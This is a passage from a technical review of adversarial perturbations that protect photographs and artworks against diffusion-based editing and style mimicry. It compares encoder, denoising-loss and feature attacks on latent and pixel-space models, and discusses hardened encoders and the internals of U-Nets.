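The target can be the latent code of a plain grey image. The gradient passes through the encoder only, so the attack needs much less computation than an attack on the whole editing process, and *MIRAGE* gives this as the reason later work concentrated on latent models. Salman and colleagues ran 200 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255 and compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the edits of the originals. The SSIM between the two sets of edits was 0.75 with random noise of the same size, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack. But the model can still follow the text prompt after an encoder attack. In the tennis example, the edited men still wore wedding suits, though the picture had visible flaws.

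Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined an encoder target with the denoising loss. For a target image $y$, they maximise

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\right\|_2^2-\left\|\mathcal{E}(x_0+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(y)\right\|_2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is the noised code of the perturbed image and the weight $w$ is $10^4$ by default. They tested the method on Van Gogh paintings with a budget of 17/255. An imitator then retrained Stable Diffusion on the protected paintings using DreamBooth, which adapts a model's weights to a few pictures.

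The choice of target made a large difference to the FID between the imitations and the real paintings, which was 274 without protection. With the encoder term alone, a black target raised the FID to 326, a repeated "MIST" logo to 393, and a photograph of a building to 498. Liang and Wu suggest choosing high-contrast targets, but they tried only four.

They also compared the two terms against DreamBooth, which changes the denoiser's weights and normally leaves the encoder unchanged. The terms did similar damage at first, with an FID of 393 for the encoder term and 376 for the denoising-loss term. After the imitator had cropped and resized the protected paintings, the encoder term still raised FID from 280 to 354, while the denoising-loss term gave 267 and so no protection. Against textual inversion, which learns a new word for the style and changes no weights, the denoising-loss term did better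 after the same cropping, reaching 351 compared with 303 for the encoder term and 281 without protection. The denoising-loss attack therefore seems to depend partly on the particular denoiser, while the encoder attack keeps working when someone retrains that denoiser.

AdvDM, the denoising-loss attack that Liang and colleagues introduced, has no separate term for the encoder. In a latent model its gradient still contains one:

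$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\right)\right].$$

From right to left, the factors are the error in the predicted noise, the derivatives of the denoiser, and the derivatives of the encoder. An attack that follows this gradient can raise the loss by moving the code far, even if the denoiser responds weakly to small changes in the code.

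Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, tested how much the denoiser's derivatives contribute by replacing them with the identity matrix and keeping the gradient's other two factors. This shortcut is known as score distillation sampling. At the mildest of three editing strengths, the edits had an LPIPS score of 0.511 with both the full gradient and the shortcut, compared with 0.092 for unprotected images. At the highest strength, the scores were 0.632 with the full gradient and 0.616 with the shortcut. The shortcut halved memory use to about 8 GB and cut the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30.

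The denoiser still contributes to the shortened gradient through its predicted noise. On average this prediction follows the negative of the score, so the shortcut moves the code towards less probable codes without calculating how the denoiser's output changes as the code does. The shortcut works almost as well as the full attack, which suggests that the full attack doesn't depend on finding special weaknesses in the denoiser.

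Xue and colleagues also tried lowering the denoising loss instead of raising it. If the attack worked by making the noise hard to predict, lowering the loss should not have harmed the edits. Instead, it blurred them and gave an LPIPS of 0.604 at the mildest strength, higher than the 0.511 from raising the loss, although FID was lower (199 against 252). In a survey of 53 people, a version using the shortcut had the highest average rating for spoiling edits, 4.34 out of 5, against 3.23 for PhotoGuard and 2.03 for AdvDM. Raising and lowering the loss both move the code away from that of the original photograph, which explains why both can work.

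### Testing the denoiser without the encoder

Xue and colleagues then looked for the damage at each stage of the model. They attacked 600 images (anime, portraits, landscapes and artworks) with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, using a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. After normalising pixels and codes to make them comparable, they divided the largest change in any code value by the largest change in any pixel value. The ratio reached about ten. AdvDM also produced large ratios, although its objective does not include the distance between codes.

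The ratio is a limited measure of amplification because it depends on the normalisation, and a single extreme value among the thousands in a code can make it large. The comparison also covers only the three attacks, so it doesn't show how far random noise of the same size would have moved the codes.

In a simpler check that bypasses the denoiser, Xue and colleagues encoded each attacked image, decoded it straight away, and compared the result with a full SDEdit edit. The two showed similar flaws: AdvDM produced distorted shapes and garish colours, PhotoGuard and Mist produced traces of their target image, and the loss-lowering attack produced blur. The damage is therefore already present in the latent code. However, some resemblance is to be expected because a mild edit preserves most of its starting point, and the comparison rests on example pictures without a numerical score.

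In the most direct test, they removed the encoder from the attack and ran PGD on the latent code. They allowed each normalised value to change by up to 0.5, by their estimate nearly ten times the pixel budget, and the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. In further trials, they raised the budget to sixteen times the smallest value they tried, and the edits still resembled the pictures decoded from the attacked codes. They concluded that the denoiser is robust and the encoder is the weak part.

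This result is puzzling at first, because an attacker who changes the code directly can choose any code within the latent budget, including every code that a pixel attack can produce there. If some of the pixel attack's codes spoil an edit, a good enough direct attack should find them.

The way success was measured mostly explains the puzzle. Xue and colleagues judged the direct attack by the predicted noise and by how closely the edit resembled the decoded version of the attacked code. By that standard, the pixel attacks don't fool the denoiser either, since their edits also resemble the decoded code. In both cases the denoiser works normally on the code it receives. The pixel attacks change that code, so the edit looks wrong compared with the original photograph.

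Part of the failure may also come from the attack itself. Xue and colleagues suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input makes the denoiser hard to fool. This noise also makes gradients less reliable, as it does in attacks on purification. But AdvDM uses the same noisy loss and succeeds through the encoder, so unreliable gradients can't be the whole explanation. Averaging the gradient over many noise draws would give a stronger test.

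Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, repeated the direct attack in a different setting. They adapted Anti-DreamBooth, which alternates between perturbing images and retraining a copy of the model on them, to perturb codes instead. They then retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the attacked codes with DreamBooth. The attacked codes showed unexpected changes of style when decoded, but the retrained model's pictures differed little from these decoded images. Training or freezing the model's text encoder made no significant difference.

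The repeat experiment supports the idea that the denoiser adds little damage of its own, but it is a weaker test than the original. Yang and colleagues limited the latent perturbation to 16/255, a common budget for pixels, although pixel attacks can move the latent code several times as far. Their evidence also consists of example pictures.

### Attacking the model module by module

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attacked eight types of module in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. If $f^m(x,p)$ is the output of module $m$ for image $x$ and prompt $p$, they look for the perturbation that changes this output most:

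$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<0.1}\ \left\|f^m(x_0+\delta,p)-f^m(x_0,p)\right\|_2 .$$

When the module belongs to the denoiser, this is a feature-directed attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, which is larger than the budgets above. Each attack took 15 gradient steps, and attacks on the denoiser's modules covered all the denoising steps.

The test set had 100 photographs with five editing prompts each. The table gives the SSIM between the edits of the attacked and clean images, and a CLIP score for how well the edit matches its prompt. Lower values mean more damage. ResNet blocks are groups of convolution layers whose output the network adds to their input.

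| Module attacked | SSIM | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.226 | 33.82 |
| Quantisation layer after the encoder | 0.250 | 34.54 |
| Denoiser, ResNet blocks | 0.076 | 29.89 |
| Denoiser, self-attention | 0.108 | 32.37 |
| Denoiser, cross-attention | 0.250 | 34.48 |
| Denoiser, feed-forward layers | 0.096 | 31.72 |
| Layer before the decoder | 0.169 | 33.17 |
| Decoder | 0.223 | 34.14 |
| None (Gaussian noise added) | 0.198 | 34.18 |
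| None (clean image) | 1.000 | 34.74 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the denoiser, especially its ResNet blocks, is the most vulnerable part of the model. But every one of these perturbations enters through the encoder, so the gradient for a ResNet block contains $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ as a factor, just as the gradient of the denoising loss does. The ResNet attack may have worked by moving the code far in a particularly damaging direction, and a denoiser can hardly produce a good edit from such a code. The table therefore ranks possible attack objectives rather than the fragility of the modules.

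The encoder attack in this comparison was also surprisingly weak. Measured by SSIM, it did less damage than Gaussian noise, whereas Salman and colleagues found that it did clearly more. Several differences could explain this. Salman and colleagues took 200 steps and pulled the code towards a chosen target, while Zhang and colleagues took 15 and pushed it away from the original in any direction. Zhang and colleagues also used strong edits, starting with noise added 70% of the way. Even Gaussian noise on the photograph cut SSIM from 1 to 0.198, which left little room to distinguish a moderate attack from a harmless one.

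The ranking also changed with the model. In InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions, the encoder attack did more damage than the ResNet attack by SSIM (0.125 against 0.153), but the ResNet attack lowered the CLIP score more. In the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that fills in masked areas, the ResNet attack did more damage by SSIM (0.219 against 0.255), but the encoder attack did slightly more by CLIP score (33.04 against 33.44).

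But Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests show that the encoder can't explain everything either. They computed perturbations on one version of Stable Diffusion and tried them on another. The source version hardly mattered for encoder attacks. Version 1.5 scored 33.82, 33.82 and 33.84 on the CLIP measure with perturbations from versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, as one would expect if the three encoders were almost the same. The source mattered a great deal for ResNet attacks, where version 1.5 scored 29.89 with its own perturbations, 31.40 with those from version 1.4, and 33.94 with those from version 2.1. The last score is close to the one for Gaussian noise.

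The ResNet attack's perturbations transferred less well than the encoder attack's. The two should have transferred about equally well if the ResNet attack worked only by exploiting the encoder, so the denoiser must also help determine which changes to the code do harm. This fits the results with *Mist*, where the denoising-loss term did worse than the encoder term against DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser, but better against textual inversion, which leaves it unchanged.

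The two studies are easier to reconcile if the encoder supplies most of the movement and the denoiser affects which movements do the most damage. Xue and colleagues' direct attack doesn't rule this out, because it used the denoising loss and didn't maximise the distance between internal features. Separating the two effects would require attacking the ResNet features by perturbing the code directly, within a fixed latent budget, or at least recording how far each pixel attack moved the code. Later feature attacks on latent models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also note that attacking the features at every denoising step may not be the best strategy, so the true ranking of the objectives could differ.

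### Can a better encoder stop these attacks?

One way to test the encoder's role is to replace it and leave the rest of the model alone. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, did this with an encoder they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to cause errors. They started from Stable Diffusion's encoder and kept the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ fixed. For each training image, PGD first finds a perturbation within 8/255 that makes the decoded image as unlike the original as possible. The encoder then learns to minimise

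$$\left\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))-x\right\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\!\left(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)),x\right)+a\,L_{\text{orig}}(x).$$

The last term penalises any difference between the new and old encoders' codes for the clean image. Without it, the existing denoiser might not work with the new codes. Training took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

Lee and colleagues then edited 100 photographs that they had protected with PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze, a tool for artists that also shifts an image's code. The FID between the edits of the protected and original photographs fell as follows:

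| Protection | Standard encoder | Hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

CLIP-based similarity between the two sets of edits also rose, from 0.72 to 0.88 for PhotoGuard. Changing only the encoder removed much of the protections' effect, which is some of the clearest evidence that they work through the encoder. This doesn't settle the dispute about ResNet blocks, since none of the three tools targets the denoiser's internal features.

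Hardening the encoder did little harm to its reconstructions of clean photographs. On a standard test set, PSNR improved from 23.68 to 24.46 dB and LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Reducing the weight $a$ from 0.01 to 0.001 made the encoder better at reconstructing PhotoGuard images, with FID falling from 28.5 to 19.9, but Lee and colleagues kept the larger value to protect quality on clean images. Removing the last term altogether nearly doubled the FID of clean reconstructions, from 7.9 to 15.5.

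Lee and colleagues therefore tested their encoder against adversarial images, but these came from existing tools designed around the standard encoder. A harder test would use new perturbations computed against the hardened encoder itself. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell sharply once attackers computed better gradients, which is a reason to wait for that test before calling the encoder robust. The present result is already bad for the owner of the tennis photograph, though, because a stranger can swap in the hardened encoder without retraining the denoiser, and the owner can't adapt an image that is already posted.

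Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, dealt with a different disturbance: random errors in the codes that the denoiser passes to the decoder. During training, the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each value of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw. When $\sigma$ is small, the reconstruction error is approximately

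$$\left\|x-\mathcal{D}(\mu)\right\|_2^2+\sigma^2\,T(\mu),$$

where $T(\mu)$ is the sum of the squared derivatives of the decoder. Training can reduce this error by shrinking $\sigma^2$, and with the usual settings it fell to about $10^{-8}$. The codes of real images then crowd into a thin region, and a small sampling error can take a code outside it, where the decoder produces poor images.

To counter this, Li and colleagues add a term proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, with weight $\lambda$ and a tiny constant in the denominator for stability. The two effects balance at $\sigma^4=\lambda/T(\mu)$, so the variance is larger where the decoder is less sensitive. In one comparison the variance rose to 0.06. For two kinds of encoder and decoder, the FID of generated images improved from 22.25 to 19.70 and from 19.85 to 15.50, while PSNR fell by a little under 1 dB in each case. Their largest model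 reached an FID of 1.18, compared with 1.35 for the model they built on.

Li and colleagues tested robustness only to sampling noise, not to adversarial images. Their method trains the decoder to tolerate random changes to the code, but it doesn't limit how far a chosen pixel pattern can move the code. Spreading the codes of different images further apart could make the encoder more sensitive to pixel changes.

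## Attacks on the denoising loss of pixel-space models

A pixel-space model has no encoder, so an attack on its edits has to disturb the denoiser itself. Xue and Chen ran the same denoising-loss attack on pixel-space and latent models. With a budget of 16/255, the attack badly damaged the edits of every latent model they tried but hardly changed those of the pixel-space models.

### The same attack on six models

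The three pixel-space models are all U-Nets. Guided Diffusion was trained on ImageNet and generates 256×256 images. The other two are stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image system trained on 1.2 billion captioned images. Stage I generates a 64×64 image, and stage II upscales it to 256×256. The latent models are Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, the transformer by Peebles and Xie.

Xue and Chen tested Guided Diffusion and DiT on ImageNet validation photographs (1,000 in the main text, but 500 for Guided Diffusion in the appendix). They tested the other four models on 400 cartoons, portraits, landscapes and artworks. For each model, they used PGD to raise the denoising loss, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and then edited the clean and attacked images with SDEdit. The table gives the scores at 16/255, with the score for the edited clean image before the arrow and the score for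 the edited attacked image after it.

| Model | Works on | FID | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent codes | 44 → 225 | 0.68 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent codes | 45 → 226 | 0.73 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.62 |
| DiT | latent codes | 131 → 220 | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 → 110 | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 → 188 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
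| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 → 86 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.15 → 0.21 |

The attack raised FID by 181 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 1 for Guided Diffusion, and raised LPIPS by 0.42 and 0.05 respectively. Even with a perturbation budget of 4/255, FID rose by 68 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Differences in scoring could not plausibly explain such a large gap between the two models.

The attacks did have some effect on the pixel-space models, though. SSIM for Guided Diffusion fell by 0.00, 0.02 and 0.09 at budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255. Faint speckle lowers SSIM roughly in proportion to its variance, which quadruples when the speckle's amplitude doubles. The figures are therefore consistent with a fixed share of the perturbation surviving the edit as faint speckle and doing no other harm. Running random noise of the same size through the models would have tested this, but Xue and Chen didn't do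 so.

Of the three pixel-space results, the one for Guided Diffusion is the most informative, because it has neither of the complications that affect the two DeepFloyd IF results. Stage II of DeepFloyd IF receives a 64×64 copy of the picture as a second input, and Xue and Chen held this copy fixed during the attack and perturbed only the large image. If the copy stayed clean, it gave the denoiser information about what the picture should look like. Stage I works on 64×64 images, which give an attacker only a sixteenth as many values to change as 256×256 images do.

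No two of the models differ only in whether they use an encoder. Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF share the test images but differ in network and resolution, and Guided Diffusion and DiT differ in the type of denoiser. The comparison shows that this attack fails on these pixel-space models, but the evidence that the encoder explains the difference comes mainly from the experiments that bypass or replace it.

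### Other attacks on the output

Xue and Chen also tried two attacks with different objectives. One was the diffusion attack by Salman and colleagues, which optimises the finished edit. It failed on the pixel-space models, though Xue and Chen show this only with example pictures and give no scores. They call it the strongest attack on latent models in the main text but find no clear advantage over other methods in the appendix. The resources needed to compute the gradient limit how thoroughly anyone can run the attack. Yang and colleagues found that tracking the gradient through just five denoising steps of a 2 GB pixel-space model took up to 25 GB of memory.

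The other was a targeted attack from Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*. They argue that existing protections are too weak because their attacks have no target. In the form that Xue and Chen give for latent models, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\mathcal{E}(y)\right\|_2^2 ,$$

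and the attacker lowers it, so that the predicted noise comes to resemble the code of a chosen image $y$. A fixed target could help because it pulls the prediction the same way at every step, so the errors can add up over the denoising process instead of cancelling. This attack also failed on pixel-space models, again on the evidence of example pictures.

In their introduction, Xue and Chen extend the finding to all seven earlier methods they tested. For PhotoGuard's encoder attack and Glaze, this is true by construction, because both work by changing an image's latent code and a pixel-space model has none. According to the appendix, Xue and Chen used Glaze only in their purification tests.

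A later workshop version, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-Based Mimicry* (2024), reports in its abstract that "adaptive attacks designed for PDMs" (pixel-space models) also fail. The abstract doesn't specify what these attacks optimised. If they targeted internal features, their failure would count against later claims that such attacks work, but it would add little if they were another attack on the predicted noise.

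Yang and colleagues describe an adaptive loss attack on a pixel-space model. Their method, AntiPure, targets the purifier that someone might run on protected photographs before retraining Stable Diffusion on them. They found that raising the purifier's denoising loss alone changed the frequency spectrum of its output but had no visible effect. AntiPure adds two terms to the loss. One raises the high frequencies in small patches of the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$. The other pushes the predicted noise toward what the denoiser would predict if given the wrong step number, which is meant to make it remove the wrong amount of noise.

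The AntiPure paper tested the attack on photographs of faces, which were purified and then used to retrain Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth. When the attack used the denoising loss alone, the retrained model's pictures had an FID of 69.1 on CelebA-HQ and 76.3 on VGGFace2. Adding both extra terms raised these to 81.2 and 90.8. AntiPure barely beat the FID of Anti-DreamBooth, which ignores the purifier and scored 78.8 and 90.3. It did better at making the faces less recognisable, with a similarity to the real person's face of 0.611 on CelebA-HQ and 0.548 on VGGFace2, compared with 0.642 and 0.594 for Anti-DreamBooth.

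These scores also include any damage from purification itself, since the main comparison has no unprotected photographs that went through the same purifier. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have broken the denoiser. Purification starts at a low noise level, where the picture's large-scale structure is already settled, so they think an attack on it can disturb only fine texture.

### What a failed attack can prove

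Let $D(\delta)$ be the damage that a perturbation $\delta$ does to an edit. Whatever perturbation an attack finds,

$$D(\delta_{\text{found}})\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b} D(\delta).$$

The damage an attack does is only a lower bound on the worst case. When an attack fails, a better one might still do far more damage, so the failure shows almost nothing about the worst case. Xue and Chen's result covers only the attacks they tried. Showing that a model is robust would require proving a limit on how much its edits can change, which they don't attempt.

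Failed attacks can be persuasive evidence of robustness if they are strong and varied. DiffPure looked robust until other researchers computed better gradients. Computing good gradients is easier here because the denoising loss needs only one pass through the network instead of a long chain of denoising steps. However, the gradient is still noisy, and Xue and Chen don't give the number of PGD steps, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly they searched for adversarial perturbations.

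Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack on a classifier behind a diffusion purifier in effect targets the diffusion model, whose outputs then follow an adversarial distribution. If so, small pixel changes can steer a pixel-space diffusion model. This is compatible with the result on edits, because a classifier's output may change after a shift that a viewer would hardly notice, whereas a spoiled edit has to look wrong.

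The choice of loss is a more serious problem. Take the perturbed image $x_0+\delta$, add noise, and let $\hat x_0$ be the estimate of the clean image that follows from the predicted noise. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\left\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\right\|_2^2=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left\|\hat x_0-(x_0+\delta)\right\|_2^2 .$$

The denoising loss measures how far the estimate lies from the *perturbed* image. If the denoiser removes the perturbation and returns $x_0$, the edit is unharmed, but the loss is $\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\|\delta\|_2^2$. At step 100, where the fraction is about 9, this loss is about 0.14 per colour value for a perturbation that uses its full budget of 16/255. If the denoiser instead keeps the perturbation and returns $x_0+\delta$, the loss is zero.

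An attacker can therefore raise this loss in a pixel-space model by finding patterns that the model removes. Lowering the loss favours patterns that survive, but within a tight budget these may show up in the edit only as faint speckle. The same formula holds for latent codes, but there much of the damage comes from the shift in the code, whether the loss rises or falls. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the budget goes into removable patterns. Xue and Chen's table reports scores only for the edits, so it doesn't show whether the loss rose without harming the picture or hardly rose at all.

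Loss attacks can also fail on models that have an encoder. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) tests one on image editors with transformer denoisers. These editors encode the photograph and use it as a reference while they denoise a separate latent code. Perturbing the photograph to raise the model's prediction error has no meaningful effect, even when the attack concentrates on the noisiest steps. The attack on DiT in the table succeeded, but there SDEdit started from the photograph's own code. Evidently, the way a photograph enters the model matters, as does the space in which the model denoises.

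### Where the disturbance goes inside a U-Net

Yang and colleagues examined the internals of a pixel-space U-Net during a denoising-loss attack. They resized 200 photographs of faces to 256×256 and ran 150 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255, drawing the noising step at random from 1 to 100. In their main experiments, they apply this budget to pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. If they did the same here, the budget equals 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

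They then passed the clean and attacked images through the network and recorded the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations after each block. The network has 18 downsampling blocks, one middle block and 18 upsampling blocks. The activations hardly differed in the downsampling and middle blocks. The difference grew large about halfway through the upsampling blocks, then shrank before the output.

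Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute this peak to the skip connections. In their account, the disturbance grows as the activations pass from block to block. Near the output, the skip connections bring in copies of activations from the earliest layers, which are still similar for the clean and attacked images. These copies dilute the disturbance, so the two outputs end up close together.

This is plausible, but the measurement doesn't test it. One test would be to run the network on the attacked image while replacing the skip connections' copies with those from the clean image. If the copies suppress the disturbance because they are nearly clean, making them fully clean should reduce it further. If the output differed just as much, the disturbance would have to come through the bottleneck.

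The peak could also reflect differences in activation scale, since some blocks may produce larger values than others and a raw squared difference depends on that scale. Dividing each difference by the typical size of that block's activations would remove this effect, but Yang and colleagues don't mention doing so. Averaging can also hide a change confined to a few channels. If one of 512 channels in the middle block shifted by 1 everywhere and the rest didn't change, the mean squared difference would be only about 0.002.

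The differences also grew at later noising steps, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the growing noise coefficient $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. That coefficient matters directly only if each image received its own noise draw, and they don't specify whether it did. If both images received the same noise, it would cancel in the difference between the two inputs, leaving $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$, which shrinks slightly as $t$ grows. With separate draws, the inputs at step 100 would typically differ by about 0.45 per value because of the noise alone, several times the size of the perturbation.

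To remove the perturbation, the denoiser has to predict different noise for the clean and attacked images. If the same noise is added to both images and the denoiser predicts identical noise for them, its estimates of the noise-free images differ by exactly $\delta$, so the perturbation passes through the step unchanged. Similar noise predictions therefore don't mean that the denoiser removed the perturbation.

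Even if the measurement is sound, it describes only the perturbations that this attack found. PGD was used to increase the error at the output, not to move the middle features. Suppose one pixel pattern moves those features by 10 units and another, equally faint, moves them by 0.1. If the second pattern raises the loss more, the attack will return it, and the middle block will appear stable. Shih and colleagues' attack maximises the movement of the middle features, so it would return the first pattern, though that might not spoil the edit.

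### The new pixel-space transformers

Xue and Chen say they tested both U-Nets and transformers, but their only transformer, DiT, denoises latent codes, so their evidence on pixel-space models comes entirely from U-Nets. Pixel-space generation has since revived, with transformers as the denoisers. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) review these models in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, including JiT, a plain transformer that works on large image patches, and PixelDiT. Another, HiDream-O1-Image, represents pixels, text and task conditions as tokens in one shared space and can edit images from written instructions.

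No one appears to have published an adversarial test of any of these models. Recent work on protecting photographs still concentrates on latent editors. *SPIN* (2026) computes its perturbations from an estimate of the clean latent code, and *Copying As Defense* (2026) deals with transformers that process patches of latent codes. *Copying As Defense* also mentions that computing gradients through editors with billions of parameters is computationally demanding, which would affect attacks on large pixel-space models too.

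The U-Net results may not carry over to plain transformers. A plain transformer has no bottleneck and no skip connections from early layers to late ones, so Yang and colleagues' explanation for the shrinking disturbance wouldn't apply. Its first layer also combines all the colour values in a patch, and a 16×16 patch has 768. By the same rough calculation as for the encoder, a pattern whose signs match the layer's weights could move one value of the token about 28 times as far as a random pattern would. But unlike a separately trained encoder, this layer is trained with the denoiser on noisy images, which may teach it to ignore such patterns.

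Editing by instruction could make a larger difference. SDEdit denoises the photograph, which shrinks most small perturbations. A pixel-space editor that instead takes the photograph as a clean reference, as the latent editors in *DeContext as Defense* do, would not denoise it, so the perturbation would reach the network at full strength.

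## How internal features respond to random noise and to chosen directions

Yang and colleagues measured how much the activations in each block of a U-Net differed between clean and attacked photographs. However, the size of a feature change predicts little about its effect on the picture. Shifting the bottleneck features in one direction can make a face smile, while a random shift of the same size barely changes it.

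### Size and direction

The matrix $J_t$, which turns a small change to the noised image into a change in the features, is called a Jacobian. For the bottleneck of a U-Net, a second Jacobian, $K_t$, leads from there to the predicted noise:

$$J_t=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},\qquad K_t=\frac{\partial \varepsilon_\theta}{\partial h_t}.$$

The second treats the skip connections as fixed. If $S_t$ stands for the effect that passes through the skip connections instead, a small perturbation $\delta$ of the photograph, with the added noise unchanged, shifts the prediction by

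$$\Delta\varepsilon_\theta\approx (K_tJ_t+S_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta .$$

The singular value decomposition breaks a Jacobian into separate channels of influence. It finds perpendicular image patterns $v_1, v_2,\dots$ of length 1, each of which moves the features along its own direction $u_i$ by an amount $s_i$, so that $J_tv_i=s_iu_i$. The pattern with the largest $s_i$ moves the bottleneck farthest for its length, so it is the best small perturbation under an $\ell_2$ budget. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, express the same idea as a pullback metric, which measures an image change $v$ by the length of the feature change it causes:

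$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2=v^\top J_t^\top J_t\,v .$$

An invented example shows how far these lengths can diverge. Take a noised image of two pixels, a bottleneck of two values, no skip connections, and

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}5.5&4.5\\4.5&5.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}2.55&-2.45\\-2.45&2.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Pixel change | Length | Feature change | Length | Change in predicted noise | Length |
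|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |

Brightening both pixels moves the features ten times as far as brightening one and darkening the other, but changes the prediction only a fifth as much. An attacker who maximised feature movement would therefore choose the wrong pattern in this example. The strong directions of the two Jacobians may align better in a real denoiser, but this would need to be measured.

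### Editing through the bottleneck

Image editing provides the clearest evidence that some feature directions have strong effects. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) introduced Asyrp, an h-space editing method, and tested it on pixel-space U-Nets trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

To edit a photograph, they first run DDIM in the noising direction to find the starting noise that reproduces it. They then denoise again, adding an offset in h-space that a small extra network supplies. This network is trained to shift the picture's CLIP embedding in the direction that leads from, say, "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty for other changes. Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, and the denoiser's weights stay fixed.

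The offsets behave much like directions in a vector space. An offset optimised on one face makes other faces smile too, and the average offset over 20 faces works almost as well. Doubling the offset strengthens the smile, and reversing its sign reverses the change, although the training never covered negative values. Adding the offsets for two attributes produces both attributes.

For a smile, the offset acts from step 1,000 down to step 513. Ordinary denoising follows, with fresh noise added in the last 167 steps to sharpen the result. *GeoNaviDiff* still uses this three-stage schedule.

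Kwon and colleagues explain why Asyrp uses the altered features in only one of the two terms of a DDIM step, the clean-image estimate $P_t$. Suppose the altered features shift the predicted noise by $\Delta\varepsilon$, and the sampler uses the shifted prediction in both terms. The next image then changes by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\varepsilon .$$

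At step 500 of the standard schedule, the bracket is about −0.005. If the shift enters only $P_t$, the factor is about −0.96, roughly 180 times larger in magnitude. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a symmetric shift has a negligible effect.

That holds for a single step but not necessarily for a whole run. In an ordinary DDIM step, the same small bracketed factor multiplies the model's entire noise prediction, and many of these small contributions together turn noise into a picture, so a shift that keeps pointing the same way can build up. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* supports this, because its edits also work without the asymmetry.

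Someone who edits an adversarially perturbed photograph runs an ordinary sampler, in which a given feature change has far less effect per step than in Asyrp. The same feature change would therefore do less in an attack than a striking Asyrp edit suggests.

The same 2023 paper finds directions without any text description. One method takes the principal components of bottleneck features from many images, which are the directions in which the features vary most. These directions apply to all images. Another method finds directions specific to one image from the singular vectors of $K_t$, the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the output. For a 256×256 face model, this matrix has about 6.4 billion entries, so the paper uses power iteration, which avoids computing the full matrix. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $K_t$ and then by $K_t^\top$, rescales it, and repeats. If the largest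 singular value is twice the next, each round quadruples the leading direction's share relative to the second direction's.

### Random changes of the same size

Kwon and colleagues also replaced the smile offset with random vectors of the same length. The faces changed only a little and stayed realistic. Random vectors three times as long produced varied but still realistic changes. When the researchers instead added a random vector to the predicted noise, matching the length of a smile edit to that noise, the images became severely distorted.

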